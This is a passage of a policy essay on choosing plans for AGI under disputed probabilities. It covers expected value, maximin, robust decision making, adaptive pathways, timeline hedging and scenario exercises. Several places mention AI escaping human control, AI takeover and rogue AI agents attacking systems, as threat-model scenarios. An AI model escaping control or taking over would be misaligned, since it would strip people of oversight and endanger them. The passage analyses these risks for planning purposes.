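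Suppose a precaution costs $100 and returns $300 in one of two equally likely worlds, and nothing in the other. Acting now returns $150 on average, a net gain of $50. Someone who waits to learn which world she is in spends the $100 only if it will help. If acting late still returns $240, she gains $140 half the time, so waiting gains her $70 on average. If acting late returns only $150, waiting gains her $25 on average, and acting now is better. The two choices are equally good when acting late returns $200.

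A wider range of outcomes can be a reason to do less for now. If a precaution costs 100 and is certain to return 150, acting now gains 50, while acting later, with four fifths of the benefit left, gains only 20. If the return is instead equally likely to be 0 or 300, acting now still gains 50 on average, but waiting to learn the return gains 70, because the precaution can be skipped if it would return nothing.

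Waiting is attractive here partly because she can't recover the 100 once she has spent it. If she could get back at least 40 of it in the world where the precaution proves useless, acting now would be at least as good as waiting. Waiting also helps only if she learns in time whether the precaution will be useful, and she may not if the outcome depends on chance. An immediate and reliable answer would be worth up to 30 to her if late action returns 240, and up to 50 if it returns 150.

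In climate policy, both the precautions and the harm are hard to undo. Pindyck notes that money spent on insulation or more efficient cars can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which favours acting early. Weitzman thinks "wait and see" suits pollutants that clear quickly. He estimates that about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after a century, and about 20% after a thousand years.

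AGI raises the same conflict. Governments may spend heavily on precautions they turn out not to need, but extinction or the lock-in of a bad regime would be hard or impossible to reverse. A government that postpones building AGI keeps its options open, as it does by leaving the valley alone, but if it postpones only its precautions while companies go on building, it may have fewer options each year.

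Spending a little now can sometimes keep late action effective. If spending 20 today meant that late action would still return the full 300, then spending it and waiting would be worth 80. That is better than either acting now or simply waiting, whether late action would otherwise have returned 240 or 150. Training inspectors before anyone knows which AI systems will need inspecting could be one example.

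## How can one choose a plan when the probabilities are disputed?

Advisers can agree about what every plan would achieve in every future and still recommend different plans, because they disagree about how likely those futures are. Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for AGI. Plan A prepares for gradual change, plan B prepares for rapid change, and plan C does some of each. These invented scores show how well things would turn out in three possible worlds, with 10 the best:

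| Plan | Gradual change | Rapid change that goes well | Rapid change that goes badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: prepare for gradual change | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| B: prepare for rapid change | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| C: mixed | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Each plan beats each of the others in at least one world, so the scores alone don't settle the choice.

### Averaging over the worlds

The standard rule is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, which is its average score with each world weighted by its probability. Three advisers with different probabilities would get these results:

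| Probabilities, in the same order as the worlds above | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 4.3 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 7.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 45%, 30%, 25% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

The adviser who thinks the worlds are equally likely recommends B, the one who mostly expects gradual change recommends A, and the one whose view falls between theirs recommends C.

The advisers may not need to settle all their differences. C scores 4 points less than A in the gradual world and 4 points more in each of the others, so A is better than C only if gradual change is more likely than not. B is the best plan if the chance of gradual change is below 33%, and C is best if it is between 43% and 50%. Between 33% and 43%, the choice also depends on how likely rapid change is to go well. The advisers can therefore concentrate on how likely gradual change is, and even a rough estimate may be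 enough.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known defence of maximising expected value in 1954. He showed that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and chose the option with the highest expected value to her. There is still dispute over whether people should meet those conditions when they know very little.

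### Guarding against the worst

A planner who uses the maximin rule ignores probabilities and compares only each plan's worst result. The worst score is 0 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C, so she chooses C.

Abraham Wald, another statistician, developed the rule in the 1940s by treating a decision as a game against Nature. He thought an experimenter who doesn't know what Nature will do might reasonably act as if it wanted to hurt her, though he didn't believe Nature was hostile. He recommended the rule for cases where the probabilities don't exist or nobody knows them.

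Savage proposed comparing regrets instead. A plan's regret in a world is the gap between its score and the best score that any plan achieves there:

| Plan | Gradual change | Rapid change that goes well | Rapid change that goes badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is again C. Savage thought that an individual always has some probabilities, so he defended the rule mainly for groups. People who have to act together may have no good reason to favor one member's probabilities over another's. A government whose advisers disagree about AGI is in roughly that position.

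Another approach is to set a standard for what is good enough. Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions with limited time and knowledge, called this satisficing. If the government requires a score of at least 4 in every world, only C qualifies. If the minimum is 2, B also qualifies, and if it is 5, no plan does. A minimum is easiest to justify when something drastic happens below it, such as losing the food supply or control over the army.

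### Several sets of probabilities at once

A planner can also use probabilities without choosing a single set of them. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. Someone can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns. Many people prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single set of probabilities fits these preferences, because black and red would each need less than an even chance in the unknown urn.

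In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If someone thinks the unknown urn could hold anywhere from 40 to 60 black balls, a bet on either colour might be worth only $40 to her, compared with $50 for the known urn. She can hedge by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives her an exactly even chance of winning no matter how many of the balls are black. Gilboa and Schmeidler include this preference for hedging among their conditions for consistent choice, and they relax one of the usual conditions to allow it.

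In the AGI example, the lowest expected score across the three advisers is 4.3 for A, 4.0 for B and 5.7 for C, so the government would choose C. The rule would be the same as maximin if the government considered every possible set of probabilities, and the same as maximizing expected value if it considered only one.

The difficulty is deciding whose probabilities to include. Suppose all the advisers give gradual change a probability between 55% and 70%, with the rest divided much as before. A is then the best plan, because its expected score is at least 6.25, while C's could be as low as 5.85. Adding one adviser who thinks the three worlds are equally likely switches the choice to C, however many others disagree and however poor that adviser's reasons are.

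Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object to this sort of rule because a single extreme view can determine the choice. If two plans have the same lowest expected score, the rule ranks them equally, even if one does much better under all the moderate views.

### Can anyone really avoid probabilities?

Followers of Savage object that a planner who refuses to state probabilities still acts as if she had some. If the scores are right, a government that chooses C acts as if the chance of gradual change were between a third and a half. If its officials really think the chance is 70%, with 20% and 10% for the other worlds, they give up 1.6 points on average by choosing C instead of A, and they should be ready to say why.

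Ignoring probabilities can also lead to a choice that no probabilities would support. If C scored only 5, 5 and 3, a planner using maximin or minimax regret would still choose it. But tossing a coin between A and B would give expected scores of 6, 6.5 and 3, which are higher than C's in two worlds and equal in the third. So whatever the probabilities, A or B would have an expected value at least as high as C's.

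The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence about climate change doesn't determine every probability, but still tells policymakers to estimate them and "do your best with probabilities and values". The main worry about this advice, as Mogensen and Thorstad describe it, is that the plan that looks best given someone's best guess may be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence just as well.

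Working out which probabilities would justify a plan is a good way to test it, and often exposes a bad one. A planner can do this without first claiming to know whether the chance of gradual change is 40% or 45%.

### A few scenarios

Planners also have to decide which worlds and plans to put in the table. In scenario planning, they start with the decision they face and list the forces that could affect it. They pick the forces that are important and hard to predict, and write a few detailed stories about how these could develop. They then ask how each plan would fare in each story, revise the plans, and choose early signs that would show which story is coming true.

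Peter Schwartz, who wrote an influential guide to scenario planning, recommends using just two or three scenarios to keep the work manageable. The scenarios don't need probabilities, so people who disagree about the odds can still work on them together. Planners often also look for the assumptions that must hold for a plan to work. Plan A, for example, depends on change being slow.

With so few scenarios, planners can easily miss the one that matters. For example, the table has no scenario in which change is gradual for ten years and then suddenly rapid, although a government that had adopted A might be least prepared for that one.

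### Thousands of scenarios

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use computers to consider hundreds to millions of scenarios. They designed their method, robust decision making, for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely things are, or how to value the results. They took the term "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy.

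The analysts begin with four lists: the actions available, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the possible relationships among them. A computer model combines these into a large number of futures and calculates how each plan does in each. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, adjust the plans, and run the model again. They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across most of the futures, even if it is the best in only a few.

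David Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to study whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for energy-efficient technology. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, the study compared a tax alone, a subsidy alone, and both together. Its model simulated many energy users with different preferences, whose decisions affected the economy and therefore one another's later decisions.

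Some numbers in the model were well known, such as the 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation. Others were known only to within a range, such as the elasticity of growth with respect to energy costs, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1. There were far too many combinations to test, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then varied the five quantities that mattered most to the decision, held the others at their averages, and calculated each strategy's regret.

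Robalino and Lempert found that the combined strategy can do better than a tax alone if energy users have different preferences and either the new technologies become more worthwhile as more people use them or people learn about them by adopting them. They also mapped which strategy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of the economy departing from textbook assumptions about learning and scale. The combined strategy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high. Governments could use the map to see which disagreements about the probabilities would change their choice, although it didn't tell them what the probabilities were.

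Lempert and colleagues applied the method to sustainable development over the 21st century. They rejected several strategies before finding one that did well under four ways of valuing the results. This strategy sets environmental targets ten years ahead, and governments adjust their policies every year to meet them, unless this becomes too expensive. A group of RAND experts, standing in for people with different interests, then invented surprises to test it. Lempert and colleagues also described the futures in which the strategy still fails, so that anyone who adopted it would know the risks they were taking. They meant this as a demonstration of the method, not as policy advice.

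It is hard to tell whether the method leads to better decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that it is too recent for anyone to have seen its long-run results. Researchers have mostly studied how decision-makers use the tools and what they think of them. So the case for the method rests mainly on how sensible it seems and on the poor record of plans built around a single forecast.

### Plans that change course

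A government can choose a plan that it can change later. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method called adaptive pathways, in which planners choose a long-term vision, commit to some early actions, and decide in advance how they will make later choices.

In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*, Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain that any measure may stop meeting its goals once conditions have changed enough, which they call an adaptation tipping point. Planners estimate what conditions would bring each measure to that point and which measures could replace it. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with tipping points as the stations where a line ends and people have to change. They also choose signals for when to switch measures or reconsider the plan. Dutch planners have used the method for the Delta Programme,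 which protects the Netherlands from floods.

A signal has to come early enough to leave time for the next measure. Suppose a dyke protects a city until the sea has risen by 60 cm, and a storm barrier takes 20 years to build. If the sea may rise by 2 cm a year, the city has to start building when the rise reaches 20 cm. If the sea turns out to rise by only 1 cm a year, a city that follows the same signal will finish the barrier 20 years before it is needed. A later signal would avoid this waste but leave the city unprotected if the sea rose quickly.

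*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests similar triggers for AI. For example, if AI systems automated more than half of AI research, planners would need to review any plan that assumes AGI is far off.

Being able to change course can also lead advisers who dispute the probabilities to agree on a plan. Suppose the government could start with C and, once it saw which world it was in, switch to the best plan for that world in time to gain half the difference in score. C would then score 8, 8.5 and 5. Its expected score would be 7.2 for the adviser who thinks the worlds equally likely, 7.8 for the one who gives gradual change 70%, and 7.4 for the third. All three would now recommend starting with C. But if switching gained only a quarter of the difference, the adviser at 70% would go back to A.

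Rapid change after AGI could leave little time to switch plans. The method suits slow sea-level rise better than a takeoff lasting a few months, unless a government can prepare its response in advance and quickly recognise the signal to switch.

### How the list affects the choice

All these methods depend on which worlds and plans people think to include. Suppose someone adds a fourth world in which AGI destroys civilisation whatever the government does, so every plan scores 0. The plans' ranking by expected value stays the same, and so do their regrets. But under maximin the three plans now tie, and none reaches the floor of 4. If B scored 1 in that world and the others 0, a planner using maximin would have to choose B, even if that world had a one in a billion chance of occurring.

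Listing only plausible worlds is sensible, but a planner who leaves out a world because it is too unlikely is still relying on probability.

The best plan under minimax regret can depend on which other plans are listed. Suppose an official proposes plan D, which scores 15 if change is gradual and 0 otherwise. D's largest regret is 10, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding D raises every other plan's regret in the gradual world by 5, which makes C's largest regret 9 and leaves A's at 7. Under the rule, the government should therefore switch from C to A because D was added, even though it would not choose D.

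Counting how many futures a plan does well in brings back the problem of counting possibilities. Martin Starr's domain criterion, which inspired robust decision making, gives equal weight to every possible set of probabilities and picks the plan that is best on the most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to an election in which each set of probabilities votes for its favourite plan. Robust decision making is more like approval voting, where each voter can support every plan that is good enough. Here are the results for the AGI plans:

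| Plan | Share of votes as the best plan | Approval if an expected score of 4 is enough | Approval if it takes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 51% | 23% |
| B | 62% | 88% | 50% |
| C | 13% | 100% | 33% |

B wins if each voter has one vote. Under approval voting, C wins if the standard for approval is 4, and B wins if it is 6.

Mogensen and Thorstad see an advantage in approval voting, because similar plans don't split the vote. If 60% of voters prefer a tax combined with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, the combination wins when each voter picks one plan. But if there are two versions of the combination, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax alone then wins with 40%. Under approval voting, they can avoid this by voting for both versions.

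They are less sure that anyone can count votes without implicitly assigning probabilities. If each set of probabilities might be the correct one, weighting the sets equally gives each world a probability of one third, and B then has the highest expected value. Defenders of vote counting can reply that no single set is correct, because the evidence is too vague to support one, so the weights aren't probabilities. That reply doesn't work when analysts count futures, as Robalino and Lempert did with their 1,611, because exactly one future will happen.

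### The price of insurance

A robust plan does worse than a more specialised plan in some futures. If change is gradual, C scores 4 points less than A. Someone who gives gradual change a 90% chance and each of the other futures 5% would expect about 9 points from A and about 6 from C, so choosing C would lower her expected score by a third.

Supporters of robust planning can reply that analysts should report this cost and let the government decide whether to pay it, as Lempert and colleagues did with the futures in which their strategy fails. Adaptive plans also reduce the cost by delaying the most expensive measures until there are signs they will be needed. But no method makes it affordable to protect against everything, so somebody has to decide which risks to leave uncovered.

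### When nobody can score the plans

The table assumes that the government at least knows how good each plan would be in each world. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know this once we count a plan's distant effects.

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues that some of this ignorance is harmless. Helping an old woman across the road slightly delays other people, which affects who meets whom and which children are born, and so changes history. If 10,000 independent effects are each equally likely to do one unit of good or harm, their total has a standard deviation of 100, so they probably won't cancel out and could easily outweigh the good of helping her. But walking past her could just as easily have had the same effects. Since we have no reason to expect them more from one choice than the other, they don't change the difference in expected value.

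*Cluelessness* describes a harder problem, in which there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, charity evaluators estimate how many young children's lives a donation for mosquito nets will save. But saving those lives also affects the size of the population, which might be good or bad for everyone else, and foreign help might weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so one can't assume they balance.

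An agency with the power to stop any dangerous AI project might prevent a catastrophe, but a later ruler might use it to stay in power forever. Suppose such effects add between −5 and +5 points to plan B in every world. If the average effect is zero, B is still worth 6 at equal probabilities. But if the average is unknown, B could be worth anything from 1 to 11, and we can't tell whether it is better than C.

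Orthodox Bayesians reply that the government should act on its best estimate, as anyone should when facing a hard question. Gregory Lewis discusses this advice to "run the numbers" in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023). Andreas Mogensen calls the advice naive because he doesn't think a single number or probability distribution can reasonably sum up such deep uncertainty. A credence is fragile if a little more evidence or thought could change it a great deal. If fragility is the problem, the government has a reason to investigate before doing anything irreversible, but it can still compare plans in the meantime.

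DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, thinks the problem goes deeper than disputed probabilities, because people haven't conceived of many of the futures that matter. He argues that someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, can't say that one strategy is better than another. In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited replies to DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional one, such as an original solution to cluelessness.

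One difficulty for DiGiovanni's view is that it is unclear which decisions it covers. People miss relevant possibilities in ordinary decisions too, yet nobody concludes that a hospital can't compare two ways of preparing for a flu outbreak. Even if he is right, his argument is about an action's total effects over all of history, so a government that wants its citizens to be safe and well fed for the next thirty years can still judge its plans by that goal. People who prepare for AGI mainly to prevent a bad lock-in can less easily set the distant future aside, because distant effects are their reason for acting.

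## What should preparation for the future after AGI look like?

Before planners can compare particular measures, they have to decide how much effort to put into preparing for an early arrival of AGI and how much for a late one. A programme that takes six years to train AI inspectors is useless if AGI arrives in three, while an emergency plan built around today's leading companies may be useless if AGI arrives in fifteen years and those companies no longer exist.

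### Hedging against an early arrival

Toby Ord thinks most people should spread their forecasts of when AGI will arrive over many years. In his essay for Forethought, he describes two common mistakes in responding to this uncertainty. Some policymakers plan for whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to resolve, but Ord expects it to last until AGI is almost here, when only blunt emergency measures will be left.

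He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by putting more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He doesn't give this advice to people who already work on AI safety. He thinks they already hedge strongly, and some may have gone further and bet on an early date.

Ord wants those people to keep some slow projects going, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. In 2009 he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance. Ord didn't know what the term meant then, but hundreds of people now work in the field.

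Ord used to think it was too late to write another book because AI might transform the world first, but he now thinks he overrated that argument. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. Ord gives AI about a 1 in 5 chance of transforming the world by then. Even if the book would be worthless in that case, the risk lowers its expected value by only about 20%.

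The 80% figure accounts only for the risk that the book comes out too late. Ord adds that few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who probably will later, so work that helps immediately is worth more, and this can matter more than the risk of being late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for both.

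### Where effort does the most good

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on LessWrong that he agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. His main argument is that a given amount of work does more good if AGI comes soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and it is easier to aim work at a world that has changed little.

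To allow for leverage, a planner multiplies the probability of each arrival time by the good her work would do if AGI arrived then. Suppose a quick project helps whenever AGI arrives, while a book helps only if AGI takes more than five years. Call the good that the quick project does after a late arrival one unit. The book then has to do this many units of good after a late arrival to be the better choice:

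| Chance that AGI arrives within five years | Quick project equally useful early and late | Quick project three times as useful early |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

For the bottom right figure, the quick project is worth 2 units on average (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1). The book has only a 50% chance of being useful, so to match the project it must be worth 4 units if it is useful.

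The top row uses Ord's probability, and the bottom row uses Greenblatt's for the full automation of AI research. This milestone probably comes earlier than the one Ord has in mind, so they may disagree less about dates than it appears from the table. Ord says that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. An exceptional book could therefore pass the hardest of the table's tests, but an ordinary one would fail most of them.

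Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AGI comes early. This is plausible for research, since researchers can move on to new problems, but less so for public campaigns and political deals. Ord warns that people who insist AGI is imminent may lose their credibility if it isn't, and that those who compromise their values to please today's leaders may find other people in charge when it arrives. An AI company can also use the claim that AGI is coming soon to justify racing towards it.

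Leverage also depends on what someone has to offer and what she is trying to achieve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It divides the good people can do into reducing the risk that AI takes over and improving the future if it doesn't. The value of reducing the risk is

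(change in the probability of avoiding a takeover) × (value of the future without one)

The note estimates that a future without a takeover is 30–50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a later and slower change makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Someone preparing for the 2027 world would therefore have to cut the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as a 1-point cut would do in the 2035 world.

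Experienced researchers and policymakers might manage that, because they can start at once. Donors probably can't, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before anyone can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars. If automation comes later, donors may also be able to pay for AI workers, which would be much easier to take on in large numbers. The note assumes that the money, people and knowledge devoted to the problem could keep growing by 10–25% a year, which would multiply them by two to six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035.

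According to the note, people who want to improve how the future goes if there is no takeover have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from their work. All these comparisons rest on judgements that others may reject. For example, the note rates the 2045 world below the 2035 one mainly on the expectation that China and other authoritarian countries will have more influence by then.

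### Planning for a world like today's

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, uses the word "nearcasting" for planning as if AGI will arrive in a world much like today's. Planners who do this can be specific because they know which companies are ahead, roughly how those companies train their AI, and which officials could regulate them. For example, they can ask what a named company should do in the month after it finds that its newest system can do all its researchers' work. Such planning takes little effort and could be very useful if AGI arrives soon.

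The assumption that AGI will arrive in a world like today's gets less reliable each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Ord points out that large language models didn't exist nine years ago. In another nine, the leading companies may have gone bankrupt, and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan may have cut the West off from its main source of chips. Planners can write down which parts of a plan depend on today's companies, laws and technology, and revise those parts every year. Most of these changes would leave intact a rule that no single person should be able to command a powerful AI alone, but they would make a contact list out of date.

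Nearcasting is also more useful for the first months after AGI than for the decades that follow. Even if AGI arrives when expected, it may change the world so much over those decades that today's institutions become a poor guide.

### Matching the response to the evidence

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to plan for, instead of arguing over exact probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like September 11 even if they think these are unlikely, because being unprepared would be so damaging.

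The review sorts policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, governments will need officials who understand AI, laboratories that can test it and forums for negotiating with one another. Imposing strict safety requirements immediately makes sense mainly if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it is far off. The review recommends that policymakers state openly which policies depend on a date, so that they know when to reconsider them.

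It also recommends acting on different evidence in different areas:

| Area | Evidence to act on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI can do in tests before release | An AI that can help design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists |
| Research, training and computing | None, since support should be continuous | These take years to pay off, and stopping and restarting is expensive |
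| Jobs and wages | Measured effects on workers | Governments can adjust their help as the effects appear |

Even in the last area, governments can't leave everything until workers lose their jobs. It takes years to pass laws, set money aside for unemployment benefits and build retraining programmes. The review adds that if AI replaced office workers very quickly, retraining might not help, because there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

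People often argue for early preparation on the grounds that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. The review accepts this argument for laboratories that test AI, which are useful even if AGI comes late, but warns that it can justify almost any precaution and that some of the resulting harms are hard to see. Badly designed rules can favour big companies over start-ups and block defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people gave up on.

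The advice to support AI research works across many possible AGI timelines, but only for people whose main aim is to keep the United States ahead. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast to control would object that such support could bring AGI closer and leave less time for the other measures.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

The review's triggers for reconsidering a plan include AI that can independently finish software projects lasting several weeks. It recommends using triggers only to start a reassessment, and cautions against "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay hard for years, but no single one of these events changed policy much. People disagreed about what each one meant, and the right response depended on circumstances that nobody had foreseen.

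An if-then commitment goes further, because someone promises a specific action if a specific thing happens. The leading AI companies have adopted safety frameworks of roughly this kind, which call for stronger protections when their systems develop certain dangerous abilities.

Suppose a company promises that if its AI gets at least half the steps right in a test of making a dangerous virus, it won't release the AI until outside experts have tried and failed to get round its safeguards. If the safeguards take six months to build and the AI's score rises by 10 percentage points every three months, the company has to start building them when the score reaches 30%. If progress is twice as fast, it has to start at 10%. If it waits until 50%, it will have to delay its product or break its promise.

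Such a commitment helps mainly against misuse and accidents. It could do harm if a careful company keeps its promise and loses its lead to a reckless one, which is a reason to bind everyone to the same rule. It also doesn't protect against dangers the test misses.

A company may also rewrite the promise when it becomes inconvenient. Greenblatt criticised one company for weakening its safety policy just as the policy was about to apply, without explaining the timing. He says much of the point of publishing a policy in advance is to let outsiders comment and press for a better one, which they can't do if it changes at the last minute.

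RAND's caution about trip wires seems right for some triggers and too strong for others. Nobody can say now what the best response would be if AI came to do more than half of all AI research, so a review makes sense in that case. But if an AI could help a beginner start a pandemic, almost everyone would agree that its makers shouldn't release it without safeguards, and putting off the decision until then would only give them time to find excuses.

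### Looking for measures that always help

In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) held a meeting that included two members of Congress to discuss "no-regrets" actions the US government could take to prepare for advanced AI. Hardly any action would literally be no-regrets, meaning the best choice in every possible future, because every action has some downside. It is more realistic to look for actions that are useful in most futures and have only small downsides in the rest. Sets of scenarios are useful for finding such actions.

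Better cyber defence helps in several very different scenarios from CFG's *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). In one ending of Plateau, a scenario in which AI progress slows, cybercrime rises but large companies and essential services withstand it because they use AI for defence. In the other ending, attackers overwhelm shops and local governments that lack such protection, and NATO and the European Union have to expand their cyber defences in a hurry.

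In Take-off, where AI improves itself until people can no longer follow its work, terrorists use a freely available AI to design a virus and release it at an airport. Intelligence agencies notice just in time, and a lockdown contains the outbreak. Governments only then start to monitor sewage for new diseases, speed up vaccine development and require ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings. These measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so a government that paid for them early would still benefit if AI progress stopped.

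RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* sets out eight scenarios about the balance of power, three of which RAND's newsletter described in 2025. In "The New '90s", the United States leads. In "Cold War 2", AGI development is spread across many actors and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. A measure that depends on American dominance, such as having the United States set the rules for everyone, could work in "The New '90s" but fail in "Cold War 2".

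Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report on a workshop that a Canadian think tank and the Canadian government held in March 2025. They suggest a different response to each of five possible situations in 2030:

| Situation | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| AI stays near its present level | Encourage people to use it, and strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced but short of AGI | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
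| Rivals each control a superintelligence | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
| One actor controls the only superintelligence | Cooperate to make sure it serves humanity |
| Nobody can control a superintelligence | Cooperate to stop anyone from building one |

International cooperation appears three times, but it means something different each time. A treaty between two countries that each control a superintelligence wouldn't look much like a treaty to stop anyone from building one. The groundwork is similar, though, such as diplomats who know one another and reliable ways to check what the other side is doing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments start on this groundwork even if the leading AI powers aren't yet willing to cooperate.

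### Rehearsing a crisis

RAND has also rehearsed AGI crises with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour exercises based on nine scenarios. In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims it already has AGI and asks the US government for support. Across six runs, participants repeatedly needed a credible way to check such claims, an established way to work with AI companies, and the ability to analyse threats and act quickly.

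Similar needs arose in other scenarios. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* found that participants responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents needed above all to know who or what was responsible. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose better biological surveillance, early warning and monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads. In all these crises, a government is better off if it can quickly find out what is happening, whatever it then decides to do.

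Information doesn't settle every question, though. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* reports that participants in the exercise about rival projects disagreed about how much danger the United States would face if China reached AGI first. Their views affected how seriously they considered steps that might speed up American AI but make a crisis more dangerous.

A measure that turns up in many scenarios has less independent support than it seems to, because scenario writers, like forecasters, know one another's work. For example, the CFG team thanks Cass-Beggs, da Mota, a RAND researcher and two members of the AI Futures Project for their advice. Two of the CFG authors also worked on *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that calls for a European preparedness plan.

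A measure can also be worth taking even if it helps in only one scenario. Stopping anyone from building an uncontrollable superintelligence would achieve nothing if AI progress stalled, but would matter more than everything else on the list if someone were about to build one.

### When protection against one danger increases another

Some measures do harm, as well as waste money, if the future is not the one they were designed for. Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI and co-wrote *Five Worlds of AI*, discusses such measures in a July 2026 personal essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He lists several ways AI could lead to disaster. People could use it for mass murder or crippling cyberattacks, it could escape human control, a few people could use it to take power, or authoritarian countries could come to dominate democracies. He thinks the most likely bad outcome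 is a "hot mess", in which many smaller problems combine.

Restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies would make it harder for terrorists to use. But it would also give those governments and companies an advantage over everyone else, including the journalists, courts and legislators who are supposed to keep them in check. Spreading AI widely would have the opposite effects. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to end well, and he prefers narrow restrictions on specific, measurable dangers.

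Narrow restrictions on AI can be better than broad ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that limiting an AI to approved users would cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance that a small group seizes power from 5% to 8%. This limit is worthwhile only if the attack would be more than one and a half times as bad as the seizure of power. Now suppose the AI stays available, but its makers block and monitor requests for help with dangerous viruses. If this cuts the chance of an attack to 2.5% and raises the chance of a seizure of power only to 5.5%, it is worthwhile as long as the attack would be more than a third as bad as the seizure. The broader limit would be better than the narrower one only if the attack were more than five times as bad as the seizure.

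The right balance also varies with the type of attack. Barak expects AI to eventually help defenders of computer systems more than attackers, because it can fix bugs cheaply and do the work of the round-the-clock security staff that a small hospital could never afford. He therefore emphasizes getting AI to defenders at least as much as keeping it from attackers. He is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks restrictions can only buy time because freely available AI keeps improving, and that governments should use the time to screen DNA orders and prepare vaccines.

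Even if Barak is right about cyber defence in the long run, attackers may adopt new tools first, and many hospitals and small companies could suffer before they catch up. In that case, giving defenders an AI some months before releasing it to everyone could be better than immediate release or permanent restriction.

Barak also describes how a restriction could help cause a war through steps that each look reasonable to the people who take them. In his scenario, people blame AI for job losses, and then a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and bans the public release of new systems, so the best AI is used only for national security and by the laboratories that build it. China becomes more secretive too. Rumours spread about what each side has, until one side believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

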